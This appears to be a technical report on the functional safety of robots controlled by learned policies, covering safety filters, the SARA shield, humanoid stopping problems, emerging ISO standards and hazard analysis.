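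The series was still unfinished in mid-2026. ISS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the Serbian standards institute, records that the comment period for Part 3, on examples of application, closed on 10 April. Reynolds & Moore's *ISO/IEC TS 22440 inside the standard* (2026), a notice for a webinar on 30 June, still described the specification as a draft that might change. The consultancy expects it to enable AI-based decision-making in robotics and machine-learning models for safety monitoring. That seems plausible given the scope, but integrators can't yet claim conformity because the specification hasn't been published.

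### Should AI perform safety functions?

Many safety engineers would keep AI out of safety functions altogether. Michael Bearman argues for this in warehouses in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026). *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reads an older standard, IEC 61508-3, as advising against AI at SIL 2 or above, because AI can make software harder to understand, predict and test. The railway industry is also cautious. A draft amendment in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* acknowledges the potential of machine learning in areas that are not safety-critical.

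The best argument for this position is that conventional sensors are good enough. A light curtain only has to detect a broken beam, not recognise a person. An assessor can list most of the ways it might fail, which nobody can do for a large vision network.

The argument for learned perception is that simple sensors miss things, such as an outstretched arm above a floor scanner's beam. A light curtain can't distinguish a hand from a sleeve caught on the robot's arm. Stackpole (2026), in *Autonomy Demands Safety*, reports that AI is already moving safety systems towards closer, more dynamic work between people and machines. Kindermann (2025), in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, expects the burden of justification to shift. Kindermann, who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs and is involved in TS 22440, says that an engineer who used AI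 in a safety function today would have to explain why, but that an engineer might one day have to explain an accident that AI would have prevented.

A camera network can make a robot cell much safer or much more dangerous, depending largely on whether it can only add stops or can also cancel the floor scanner's. Suppose the scanner fails to protect a worker in one approach out of 1,000, and the network independently misses 5% of people. If either device can stop the arm, the worker is unprotected in one approach out of 20,000. If the network can cancel the scanner's stops, the worker is unprotected in about one approach out of 20.

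Many buyers want a faster robot, which a network used only for extra stops cannot provide. To make the robot faster, the network has to relax a limit. In the example cell, allowing for an outstretched arm reduced the permitted speed at 2 m from 1.41 to 0.93 m/s. A network that detected that the worker's arms were hanging down might restore the higher speed. If it were wrong, the robot could still be moving at about 0.76 m/s when it met the worker's hand. That is below the 1.35 m/s contact limit for a blunt load and a hand with room to recoil, if the hand's own speed is ignored. But if the robot were carrying a screwdriver, the same mistake could cause a serious injury.

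An integrator could therefore let a learned system relax a limit if a conventional safeguard still keeps the system's worst mistake tolerable. Otherwise, the learned system is performing a safety function and needs the evidence required for one, and European law may require a third party to assess it. A system can also take on a safety function gradually. If a company shrinks the scanner's field because the camera has detected everyone so far, the camera has become part of the safety function, even though nobody has assessed it for that role.

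## Filters that correct a learned policy's commands

When the policy in the example cell commands 1.3 m/s against a limit of 1 m/s, the safety controller stops the arm until somebody resets it. If this happened every ten minutes and each reset took 30 seconds, an eight-hour shift would lose 24 minutes. A safety filter can prevent most of these stops. It is software between the policy and the motors that passes, alters or replaces each command to keep the robot within its limits. Here it could reduce the command to 0.8 m/s, and the arm would continue to the drawer more slowly. The safety controller stays in place in case the filter fails.

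A filter can easily cap a robot's speed, but keeping the arm clear of a moving person is harder, because a filter that acts only when the arm reaches the limit acts too late. Filters can act earlier in two main ways. A control barrier function limits how fast the robot may use up its safety margin. Reachability analysis checks before each small movement that the robot could still stop safely afterwards.

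### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a formula h that gives the robot's safety margin in its current state x. The safe set is the set of all states where h(x) ≥ 0. For an arm that must stay at least 0.25 m from an obstacle, h could be the distance to the obstacle minus 0.25 m.

The filter allows only commands that satisfy a condition on the rate of change of h, written ḣ:

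ḣ ≥ −γh

Here γ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The margin h may shrink quickly when it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it is zero. Even if h always falls at the maximum allowed rate, it follows the curve h(0) × exp(−γt), which never reaches zero. A robot that starts in the safe set therefore stays there. With γ = 2 per second, the arm may approach the obstacle at 1 m/s when the margin is 0.5 m, but only at 0.2 m/s when the margin is 0.1 m.

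Many commands may satisfy the condition, so the filter picks the one closest to what the policy asked for. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, set this out as an optimisation problem, which the filter solves at every time step:

minimise ½‖ã − a‖² subject to ḣ(x, ã) + γh(x) ≥ 0

If the policy's command a already satisfies the condition, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the closest permitted command, ã. Suppose the margin is 0.1 m and the policy commands 0.8 m/s towards the obstacle and 0.3 m/s sideways. The filter reduces the speed towards the obstacle to 0.2 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The arm then moves mostly sideways instead of mostly towards the obstacle.

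This simple version of h doesn't account for people moving or for the time an arm needs to slow down. Parma and colleagues deal with both by predicting how close the arm and the person would get during a worst-case stop. Their h is that minimum distance minus the usual allowance C. The prediction uses the person's measured speed and acceleration, whereas the conventional speed formula uses a fixed approach speed of 1.6 m/s.

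The difference is large when the person is standing still. If the example arm is moving at 1 m/s and is 0.75 m from a stationary worker, it would travel 0.35 m while stopping, leaving 0.40 m between them. Subtracting C = 0.25 m gives a margin h of 0.15 m, so the arm may continue. The conventional formula would limit it to about 0.3 m/s.

### More laps, but a less accurate path

Parma and colleagues tested two controllers on a UR10e arm and in the simulations described earlier. Method I is a least-change filter that can push the arm off its path. Method II can also slow the arm's progress along the path, and it keeps the arm inside an imaginary tube around that path.

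| Controller | Laps in 15,000 s | Waypoints reached |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional speed formula | 41 | 100% |
| Method I | 994 | 62.91% |
| Method II | 789 | 92.91% |

Method II looks much more useful than Method I despite completing fewer laps, because it follows the path more closely, and a robot that misses a waypoint may also miss the drawer handle. Its average path error in simulation was 1.4 cm, against 3.8 cm for Method I, and on the real arm its error was about half of Method I's. Both controllers followed a path planned in advance. A learned policy usually supplies only the next short stretch of movement, so Method II would need some adaptation before it could run beneath one.

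The extra speed depends on the prediction being right. If the stationary worker in the example suddenly thrust out a hand at 1.6 m/s, the arm would still be moving at about 0.6 m/s when it met the hand. Similarly, in the real test of Method II, h at times fell below zero while the arm was still moving towards the person, because the person moved too suddenly for the arm to reverse in time. The arm was already braking or starting to back away. Parma and colleagues suggest increasing C to allow for this, which would slow the arm somewhat.

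### Reachability and SARA shield

Reachability analysis doesn't try to predict what a person will do. It calculates everywhere the person could be by a given time. SARA shield, the framework that Thumm and colleagues developed, applies this to an arm with a learned policy:

1. The policy outputs a goal, and a planner works out an intended path to it.
2. In each control cycle, which lasts about 6 milliseconds, the shield plans one short step along the path followed by braking to a complete stop.
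3. It calculates all the space that each part of the arm and each part of the person's body could occupy before the arm stops. It assumes that body parts can move in any direction at up to 1.6 m/s, and it allows for measurement errors and delays.
4. If these spaces overlap, contact is possible, and the shield checks whether the arm's kinetic energy would be within the limit for that body part and type of contact.
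5. If the plan passes, the arm takes the step. If it fails, the arm follows the braking part of the last plan that passed.

The proof of safety is by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. Suppose that at some later moment it has a verified plan for stopping. If the next plan passes verification, the arm takes one step and has a new verified stopping plan. If the next plan fails, the arm carries out the previous one. It therefore always has a safe way to stop, whatever goals the policy outputs.

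Trapped body parts tolerate much less energy from sharp objects, so the shield treats every possible contact as clamping unless it can rule clamping out. It can rule it out if the person can't reach the nearby surface in time, if the gap is wider than the body part, or if the arm is moving away from the surface. These checks require a fixed map of every surface that could trap somebody. In the example cell, the map would be out of date as soon as the arm opened a drawer. The integrator could mark the drawers' full range of travel as solid, but the arm would then have to move around them at the lower speeds allowed for clamping.

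For a clamped hand, the shield uses the energy limits given earlier. The table shows the shield's energy limits for a hand that is free to move, with the equivalent speeds for the example arm.

| Shape | Energy limit, free hand | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 J | 0.29 m/s |
| Sheet | 0.9 J | 0.39 m/s |
| Wedge | 2.0 J | 0.58 m/s |
| Pointed corner | 0.375 J | 0.25 m/s |

The shield allows a wedge to transfer four times as much energy to a free hand as a blunt object can. The blunt limit comes from the robot standard and is based on pain, while the limits for sharp shapes come from the tests on animal tissue and are based on injury. Contact with a wedge might therefore hurt even within the limit. A cautious integrator could apply the blunt limit of 0.49 J to the wedge and the sheet as well. For the face, the shield allows 0.11 J in free contact with any shape.

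To check the clamping limits, Thumm and colleagues drove a Schunk arm into a force-measuring device from Pilz that is certified for ISO/TS 15066 tests. They took five readings for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts, and none of the 100 readings exceeded its limit. To test free contact, they had the arm strike a pendulum weighing between 1.1 and 6.1 kg, and the pendulum never gained more energy than the shield allowed. In the clamping tests, the researchers entered the person's position manually. The results are good evidence that the shield limits energy correctly when it has the person's correct position, but they don't show how well a camera would locate a real hand.

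In a live trial beside people, the shield let the arm cover 93.7% of the path it would have covered with no shield, compared with 55.9% for a version that had to stop the arm before any contact. Allowing contact matters most for handovers. An earlier version of the shield, described in *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), permitted contact only at 5 mm/s, so the last 5 cm of a handover could take ten seconds.

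The assumed speed of 1.6 m/s is open to question. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022), on which SARA shield builds, assumed 2 m/s, and both papers cite the same edition of ISO 13855. If the arm takes 0.4 s to stop, the higher speed adds 16 cm to the distance a person could cover in that time. The higher speed is the safer assumption wherever a worker might reach towards the arm.

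### Braking along the policy's own path

A filter that keeps people safe can still make the policy fail at its task. A policy that learned from demonstrations is most reliable in situations that resemble them. If a filter pushes the arm aside, the camera images may be unlike any in the training data, and the policy's next commands may make no sense.

SARA shield avoids this by braking along the path the arm was already following. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, adapted the idea to diffusion policies. Their filter joins each short sequence of movements into one smooth trajectory, then slows or stops the arm along it. They also left speed out of the policy's inputs, so that slowing down wouldn't itself create an unfamiliar situation.

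In a test of the filter, a Franka arm had to sort blocks while a person reached for other blocks on the same table. The arm succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 43% when a control barrier function filtered the commands instead. Recordings showed that the barrier function often pushed the arm into positions from which the policy couldn't recover.

Across all the real-world tests, which also included taking blocks from a moving hand and putting a fork into a model of a mouth, average success was 80% with path-consistent filtering and 79% with no filter. Without the filter, every attempt broke a safety limit at some point.

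In simulation, success averaged 72% with path-consistent filtering when contact was allowed and 4% with the barrier function, compared with 91% for the original policy with no filter. Most of the drop from 91% to 72% seems to have come from converting the policy's commands into joint movements, because success was only 70% when the researchers kept the conversion and switched the filter off.

Braking along the path works if the person eventually moves away, but if somebody leaves a box between the arm and the drawer, the arm could wait indefinitely. Huang and colleagues studied this by placing an obstacle directly in the arm's way. Their filter used a control barrier function, so it could steer the arm around the obstacle, but policies trained only on ordinary demonstrations then succeeded in only 5% to 40% of attempts.

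The researchers raised the success rate by changing the demonstrations, without adding more. Success rose to between 65% and 75% when the training data included curved and offset routes to the same goal, and was between 75% and 90% when it included demonstrations of avoiding obstacles. The policies still needed the filter. With it switched off, one policy trained on varied routes avoided collisions in 80% of attempts with familiar obstacles and 50% with unfamiliar ones.

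These results suggest braking without leaving the path when a person is in the way, since people usually move on, and steering around objects that stay put. Steering is worth trying only if the policy has practised more than one route.

### Training with the filter present

A developer who uses reinforcement learning can also run the filter during training, so that the policy learns what happens when the filter corrects its commands. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) compared this with adding the filter only after training. In the main test, a simulated drone had to follow a figure of eight slightly larger than the space it was allowed to use, so the filter had to intervene.

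| Training method | Score with filter | Score without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200 | 222 | 82.8% |
| No filter, penalty for breaking limits | 210 | 222 | 67.0% |
| Filter, small penalty for corrections | 214 | 31 | 0.22% |
| Filter, larger penalty for corrections | 211 | 211 | 0.22% |

The maximum score was 250. Training with the filter improved the final score by about 7%, but an ordinary penalty achieved most of that gain. The filter's more important benefit was safety during training, especially if the robot learns on real hardware. The filtered policies also flew more smoothly than the policy trained with neither a filter nor a penalty. That policy chattered, meaning that it repeatedly issued commands that would break a limit and the filter repeatedly corrected them.

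A policy trained with a filter can become dependent on it. The performance of the policy in the third row collapsed without the filter, presumably because the policy had learned to rely on it to stay within limits. Penalising corrections more heavily prevented the collapse, but all the policies still broke limits when the researchers removed the filter. An integrator should therefore treat the policy and filter as a pair, and repeat the tests if a supplier changes either one.

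Results with robot arms are similar. In Thumm and Althoff's simulated-arm experiment, when the arm had to reach random positions, the unshielded policy caused a dangerous collision in about 20% of episodes and the shielded policy caused none. Both reached their goal about 65% of the time. In a harder task where the person blocked the direct route, only the shielded policy learned to go around. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes replacing or adjusting actions so that the arm moves away from the space the person could reach, which produced smoother movement and fewer interventions on a real Schunk arm.

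*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect safety filter need not reduce performance. Such a filter changes an action only if the action would take the robot out of the largest set of states where it can remain safe forever. The best policy trained with this filter earns as much reward in the long run as the best policy that is safe without one. The proof assumes that every training episode starts in a safe state and that neither the reward nor the way the world responds to actions changes over time.

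Real filters are rarely perfect. In a simulated driving test by Oh and colleagues, a filter that simulated each action and checked that the car could still stop allowed no violations. A filter that used a neural network to estimate whether each state was safe allowed some, though fewer than training without a filter. *FAITH* (2026), which also uses a learned filter, acknowledges that its version of the theorem is not a guarantee for the controller it deploys.

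Even a perfect filter wouldn't correct a bad reward. If the reward model scores the wrong drawer above the right one, the theorem applies to that reward, and the best policy will open the wrong drawer without hitting anyone. Filtered training might make the mistake harder to notice, because there would be fewer collisions to prompt someone to check what the robot is doing.

### What "provably safe" covers

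The proofs behind these filters are useful because they hold for any policy, including one nobody understands. But each proof is about a model of the cell, and the policy can do things the model leaves out.

SARA shield's proof, for instance, depends on the integrator correctly specifying the most dangerous shape the arm might press against someone. If the integrator selects "blunt" and the policy moves a screwdriver tip-first, the shield would allow contact with about 25 times the energy limit for a pointed corner against a clamped hand. The worker could be injured even though the proof would still be mathematically correct.

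An integrator could probably solve this problem by leaving the shield on its strictest setting all the time. In simulations by Thumm and colleagues, the arm covered almost exactly as much of its path with sharp tools as with a blunt one, because most possible contacts were with a body part that could move away. The craft knife still wouldn't be safe, and in the proof, a stationary arm counts as safe even if it is holding one.

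The assumption about sensors is harder to satisfy. The proof requires the person's measured position to be within a known distance of the true one. Thumm and colleagues used a motion-tracking system, which works well in a laboratory. A camera system that mistakes a sleeve for an elbow may be wrong by a few centimetres, but if the robot's arm hides the worker's hand from the camera, there may be no limit on the error. The shield's checks would then be correct for the measured position but might not protect the worker.

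Experiments can test these assumptions only roughly. Huang and colleagues recorded no collisions in 240 filtered attempts with familiar obstacles. At 95% confidence, that rules out a collision rate above about 1.2% per attempt. At that rate, an arm making one delivery a minute could still have several collisions a day.

### From a proof to a certified function

A certified safety function also has to work when its computer or sensors fail. Thumm and colleagues call SARA shield "certifiable", which is reasonable for the method, but nobody has certified the laboratory version. Parma and colleagues tested controllers running in Python on an ordinary Ubuntu computer, and tracked the person with a commercial depth camera. Their optimiser missed its 2-millisecond deadline in 0.0004% of cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second, and the controller then repeated its previous command.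 One repeated command is probably harmless, but a safety assessor would want to know how many could occur in a row.

Turning such a filter into a safety function would require at least the following:

- **A certified way to track people.** The technical specification IEC TS 61496-4-3 covers vision-based protective devices. The tracker would need an error limit that holds when something blocks its view, or it would have to trigger a stop whenever it lost sight of someone.
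- **A safety-rated controller.** It would need to meet the required performance level and stop the arm if an answer came late.
- **Software developed for safety.** The code would need the same scrutiny as any other safety software, because a proof about an algorithm doesn't rule out a bug in the program.
- **Evidence about the robot and the cell.** The integrator would need worst-case braking data for the heaviest load, an accurate map of surfaces, and settings that the policy can't change.

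Reachability checks seem easier to certify than optimisers. SARA shield's check takes about 0.4 milliseconds and mostly compares simple geometric shapes. Thumm and Althoff object that one earlier optimisation-based filter is formally correct only if the optimiser finds an exact solution in time. A developer could reduce that problem by having the arm brake whenever the optimiser fails, as Method II does when no permitted command exists. Neither type of filter would require certifying the policy.

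Until someone certifies the filter, the limits outside it have to protect people on their own, which removes much of the filter's advantage. Parma and colleagues achieved their high lap counts by letting the arm move faster than the conventional formula permits. If a certified monitor enforced that formula around Method II, it would stop the example arm whenever it exceeded about 0.3 m/s at 0.75 m from the worker, even if the worker was standing still. The filter could prevent repeated stops by keeping the arm just below the monitor's limit, but the arm would then complete far fewer than 789 laps.

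An uncertified filter has more freedom where validated contact limits already make a collision tolerable. In the example cell, this is the case when the loads are blunt, only the worker's hands are within reach, and the space behind the hands is clear. The filter could then choose any speed below the contact limit, and a tracking error should at worst cause a bump that doesn't hurt.

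## Robots that cannot safely stop where they are

The limits described so far all work by stopping the robot, which assumes that a stationary robot is safe. This is usually true of a fixed arm with brakes, and it stays true without power or working software, so the policy can't undo it. The assumption fails for a robot that needs power to stay upright. It can also fail for an ordinary arm, depending on what the arm is touching or holding when it stops.

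### When standing still does harm

Suppose the example arm traps a worker's hand against the bench with a force of 280 N, the limit for a brief contact. If the brakes lock at the moment of greatest compression, the force stays at twice the limit for sustained contact. If the hand's stiffness is 75 N/mm, backing off by 1.9 mm would halve the force, but the arm needs power to move.

Grippers have a similar problem. A vacuum gripper may drop its load when it loses power. An 8 kg steel part that falls 1 m lands with 78 J of energy, about 160 times the limit that SARA shield applies to blunt contact with a hand. A gripper that springs closed keeps hold of the part, which is better unless the part is hot and resting against someone's arm. The integrator can't choose a gripper to suit the part if the policy might pick up either a heavy part or a hot one.

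A mobile robot can create a hazard by stopping in a doorway. A robot 0.7 m wide leaves a gap of only 0.2 m in a doorway 0.9 m wide, and if a fire alarm stops the whole fleet, robots could block several exits at once. The integrator can require the far side of a doorway to be clear before a robot enters. This rule should be enforced outside the learned policy, because a reward for fast deliveries does not encourage waiting.

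Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, warns that stopping a robot partway through an action can create its own risks. He or she recommends withdrawing the robot's authorisation at random points and comparing its response against an approved exit plan. This method suits learned policies because nobody can list in advance every situation in which they might be stopped.

### The energy of a fall

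Take a humanoid with a mass of 65 kg and a height of 1.75 m, and treat it as a uniform rigid pole that topples about its feet. Its centre of mass drops 0.875 m, which releases

E = mgh = 65 × 9.81 × 0.875 ≈ 558 J

The contact limit for a brief impact on the chest is 280 N. At that force, tissue with a stiffness of 25 N/mm stores F²/(2k) ≈ 1.6 J, and the fall releases over 350 times as much energy.

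A person underneath wouldn't absorb all the energy of the robot's fall, because the floor and the robot's joints would absorb some. Somebody standing nearby would also be hit before the robot had fallen all the way. If the top of the robot hits a person's chest after the robot has tipped 40°, it is moving at about 3.5 m/s with an effective mass of 22 kg. Under the two-mass model, the chest then absorbs about 85 J, 54 times the limit. The model is too simple to predict injuries at these energies, but no reasonable correction would bring the fall within the limit. A robot half as heavy and 1.3 m tall would still release about 207 J.

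A falling humanoid can reach anything within roughly its own height, so a person 1.5 m away may not be safe even if the robot stops walking in time.

### The fail-passive gap

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a paper by Siemens engineers, calls this problem the fail-passive gap. A conventional machine is fail-passive, meaning it becomes safe when it loses power. A walking humanoid's safe state is a balanced standstill, which lasts only as long as its balancing policy works.

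The engineers built as much of a safety system as they could from certified parts, to find out what those parts could not cover. In their cell, a Unitree G1 EDU humanoid moves one-inch cubes between two points along a conveyor. The conveyor encloses most of the workspace, which measures about 3 m by 1.5 m, and a light curtain guards the open side. A safety-rated controller sends the stop command wirelessly to a software controller on the robot's computer, which commands the walking policy to halt. The robot also halts if the messages stop arriving.

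The engineers compared the humanoid with a conventional Siemens design, in which the last link in the safety function is a pair of contactors that cut the motor power, with a dangerous failure rate of about 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. In the humanoid, the last link is the balancing policy, which runs on a computer that isn't safety-rated. Nobody has established a failure rate for that link, so the complete safety function has none either. The engineers therefore claim no performance level for the whole system.

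They did work out how long a stop takes:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 ms |
| Safety controller reads the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller runs its program | 15–40 ms |
| Wireless message arrives | 30–39 ms, or up to 192 ms before a timeout |
| Robot receives the command | 5–20 ms |
| Robot reaches a balanced standstill | 0.3–1.0 s |

The reported worst case is about 1.1 s, which matches the sum if the wireless delay is 39 ms. With the full 192 ms delay it would be about 1.27 s, which seems the better figure for a safety calculation. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2.0 m in that time, more than the 1.5 m depth of the workspace, even without allowing for the robot walking towards them or falling.

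An abrupt halt can topple a walking robot, so braking harder doesn't necessarily help. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step before stopping.

The engineers tested loss of communication in four ways, such as switching off the wireless access point, with three trials each. The robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 s every time. Twelve trials without a fall are encouraging, but at 95% confidence they rule out only fall rates above about 22%. The engineers also planned trials in which someone intrudes while the robot is walking or handling a cube, but they left the reliability results and a full set of stopping distances to later work. The study covers only one task in one cell. An interrupted grasp may leave the cube anywhere.

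### Learned monitors of whether a stop will work

In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict when a G1 humanoid could fail to stop safely. One policy performs the robot's task, and a fallback policy brings it to a stable standing pose. From the robot's current state, the network estimates the probability that the fallback would succeed without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint moving past its limit. If the estimate gets too low, the monitor triggers the fallback while it should still work.

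Failed stops would wreck real robots, so the researchers tested the fallback in a simulator. They recorded real and simulated runs of the task, loaded states from those runs into the simulator, and ran the fallback from each one. They then collected more examples where the network made mistakes. In simulation, this method needed 7,339 labelled states to reach about the same accuracy as uniform sampling did with 12,564.

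| Test | Unstoppable states recognised | Stoppable states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, after refinement | 87.9% | 94.3% |
| Simulation, most cautious threshold | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| Simulation, higher floor friction | 74.7% | 91.5% |
| Real robot, five new runs | 94.1% | 70.0% |

The friction result is worrying because a new floor covering could cause the same change. With more grip, the robot's feet no longer slip slightly as it brakes, so it can tip over them, which the network hadn't learned to predict.

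The fallback policy moves the arms to a set position without accounting for the surroundings, so an arm may hit something if the robot stops while picking or placing. Most of the unstoppable states in this task didn't involve a fall, so the results are better evidence about arm collisions than about balance.

Sun and colleagues argue that a monitor satisfies SIL 2 if it recognises more than 99% of unsafe states. That threshold applies only to safety functions needed no more than about once a year, and even for those, accuracy is only one of the requirements. Robot safety functions are normally rated by dangerous failures per hour. If once an hour the robot entered a state from which it could not safely stop, and the monitor missed 0.62% of these states, dangerous failures would be about 6,000 times as frequent as SIL 2 allows. At the setting that gives this miss rate, the monitor also rejects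 38% of the states from which the robot could stop, so it would constantly interrupt the work.

The monitor also depends on two other trained networks, because it learned from the states that one task policy visits and the outcomes of one fallback policy. Retraining either policy could make the monitor's predictions wrong. The Siemens engineers, three of whom also worked on the monitor, conclude that it could reduce the remaining risk but doesn't provide a certifiable failure rate.

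A network that can only add stops is fairly harmless on a fixed arm, but on a humanoid an unnecessary stop may cause a collision or a fall. Letting the monitor postpone a stop is worse, because if someone crosses the light curtain just as the monitor predicts a fall, the robot must either keep walking towards them or risk toppling onto them. For now, the monitor is probably most useful during development, when engineers can use it to find the states from which stops fail and improve the fallback policy.

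### Standards for robots that balance

Analysts at Counterpoint Research expect manufacturers to ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026). No published ISO standard is specific to humanoids that walk around factories. According to the case BSI published for writing such a standard, ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks but excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial workplaces.

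ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, should fill the gap. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It was a committee draft in June 2026, and in September Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) still found no publication date. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) reports that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to mid-2028. Novanta, which takes part in the working group, says the standard aims to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose the technical route. That is sensible while designs are changing so fast, but somebody will still have to decide what evidence is needed to show that a learned balancing policy is safe.

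Part 1 covers only the robot. Part 2 will cover integration, so integrators may wait longer for their requirements. Like ISO 10218-2, the draft leaves out the hazards of loads such as acids and molten metal.

ISO 13482 covers service robots in personal and commercial settings. The 2014 edition is still current, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* listed its replacement as a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. As Le Fil Robotique points out, the same humanoid may come under different standards on a production line and in a service role, so a buyer first needs to decide how the robot will be used.

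The American R15.08 series covers industrial mobile robots. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), Part 1, for manufacturers, dates from 2020 and was reaffirmed in 2026 without technical changes. It has therefore not been updated for the recent arrival of humanoids. Part 2 (2023) covers applications and fleets. The industry association A3 (2026) published Part 3, for users, in April. Part 3 includes managing changes to the robot application and its surroundings, which is relevant when a robot's policy is updated. For a wheeled robot with an arm, the series addresses much of the mobility risk that ISO 10218-2 omits.

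China has moved faster, and its first six national humanoid standards take effect on 1 April 2027. They recommend a maximum of 0.5 m/s near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). At that speed, the 65 kg robot has about 8 J of kinetic energy, compared with 558 J from a fall, so the limit mostly reduces the danger of the robot walking into someone.

### Walls, pendants and sitting down

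In the meantime, physical barriers are the main protection. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that earlier models of Digit, a humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, had to work behind them. Agility has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation and works at nine customer sites, but hours behind a barrier are weak evidence of how safely a robot works beside people. An Agility executive said that putting 150 robots in a warehouse is impractical if each needs its own plexiglass enclosure of 10 by 20 (presumably feet). The enclosures would take up about 2,800 m².

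Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work without barriers. It detects people nearby and can stop or sit down. Sitting is promising because a robot that is stable when seated could then lose power without falling far. It would need its balancing policy only until it had sat down, though sitting could take longer than halting.

Agility is also working with FORT Robotics on a pendant that lets a supervisor stop the robot, and on sensing that extends beyond the robot's own, according to *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026). Both make it easier to trigger a stop, but the robot still has to stop without falling. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes an emergency stop on an earlier Digit that kept the motors powered until the robot was safely at rest. A buyer should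 ask how reliably this works when the robot is mid-step with a full load. Digit 5 can carry 50 pounds (23 kg), and dropping that from 1.2 m would release another 270 J.

Digit 5 should ship in 2027, so most sites will depend on separation for some time. *Machines mobiles autonomes* (2026), from the French occupational safety institute INRS, finds that the safety of autonomous mobile machines in general still relies heavily on workplace measures. It recommends signs, clear routes and staff training because safety scanners can't handle every situation a machine meets.

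### When balance and the task share a policy

A safety controller on a fixed arm can override the policy and apply the brakes. On a humanoid, a single trained policy may both reach for a box and keep the robot upright. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes a robot built around a model of this general kind. If a filter changes the arm command, the legs may continue to compensate for an arm movement that is no longer happening.

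Suppose the 65 kg robot holds a 10 kg box 0.5 m in front of its ankles. To keep the combined centre of mass above its ankles, it leans back until its own centre of mass is 7.7 cm behind them. A safety function then opens the gripper. If the robot's heels extend only 6 cm behind its ankles, it will tip over backwards unless it quickly shifts its weight or takes a step.

Slowing down is difficult too. SARA shield can brake a fixed arm along its intended path because the arm is stable at every point on that path. A walking robot can't take the same stride at a quarter of the speed, because gravity would tip it over before its foot landed.

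A learned reward can make stopping harder without anybody noticing. Suppose two gaits both deliver the box, but the reward model scores the faster one slightly higher. If the faster gait leans further forward, the robot will spend more time in states from which it can't stop safely. A penalty for falling won't correct this if the robot falls only when interrupted and nobody interrupts it in training. Developers should issue stop commands at random moments during training and repeat the stopping tests after every update.

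Developers can also separate walking from task control. The Siemens cell used the G1's own walking policy, while the safety-rated controller managed the sequence of tasks. This lets a developer change the task without retraining the walking policy, although heavy loads and fast arm movements will still disturb the robot's balance. If the job doesn't require legs, a wide, heavy wheeled base is simpler because it stays upright when the power goes off.

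## Hazard analysis when the task is learned

The limits described so far apply to the robot's motion. An arm that is slow, stable and perfectly monitored can still hand somebody a knife, so the integrator also needs a risk assessment that covers what the robot is doing. According to Hartmann and colleagues, ISO 10218-2:2025 now relies on ISO 12100 for the assessment process instead of setting out its own, and adds the details of robot applications that the assessor must consider.

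### The ISO 12100 procedure

The procedure has six steps:

1. The assessor sets the limits of the machine, including its intended use, its users, the space it needs and its working life.
2. The assessor identifies the hazards in each task, in every phase of the machine's life.
3. For each hazard, the assessor estimates the risk from the severity of the possible harm and its probability. The probability depends on how often people are exposed, how likely the hazardous event is, and whether they could avoid the harm.
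4. The assessor decides which risks are too high.
5. The designer reduces those risks in a fixed order of preference. Removing the hazard by design comes first, then guards and protective devices, then warnings and instructions.
6. The assessor repeats the process, because a protective measure can create a new hazard, and tells users about the residual risk.

Intended use means use that follows the instructions supplied with the machine. The assessor must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the designer did not intend but which results from readily predictable human behaviour. For example, a worker might prop open a guard to save time.

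Spoken or typed requests create many new kinds of foreseeable misuse. A worker in the example cell might ask for "something to open this box", and the policy could correctly select the craft knife as the best tool. Workers might also use nicknames for parts, make requests as a joke, or talk over one another.

The wrong-drawer case is different because the worker asked for a plastic housing and did nothing wrong. ISO 12100 also covers malfunctions, including those caused by design errors, and that seems the right category. If an integrator calls the event misuse, the remedy will probably be more training for the worker, which wouldn't stop the arm from opening the knife drawer.

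### The 22 tasks and the robot's own task

According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2011 task list was mostly about operation, setting and maintenance. Several of the 22 tasks in the new list take a different form when the robot runs a learned policy:

- During commissioning, developers may fine-tune the policy in the cell, with people standing near an arm whose behaviour is still changing.
- An application change may be as small as putting a new part in a drawer. Nobody has to edit a program, so nobody may realise that the application has changed.
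- Software integration includes installing new network weights, which can change the arm's behaviour everywhere in the cell.
- Reinstallation may put the same policy in front of a different background or under different lights.

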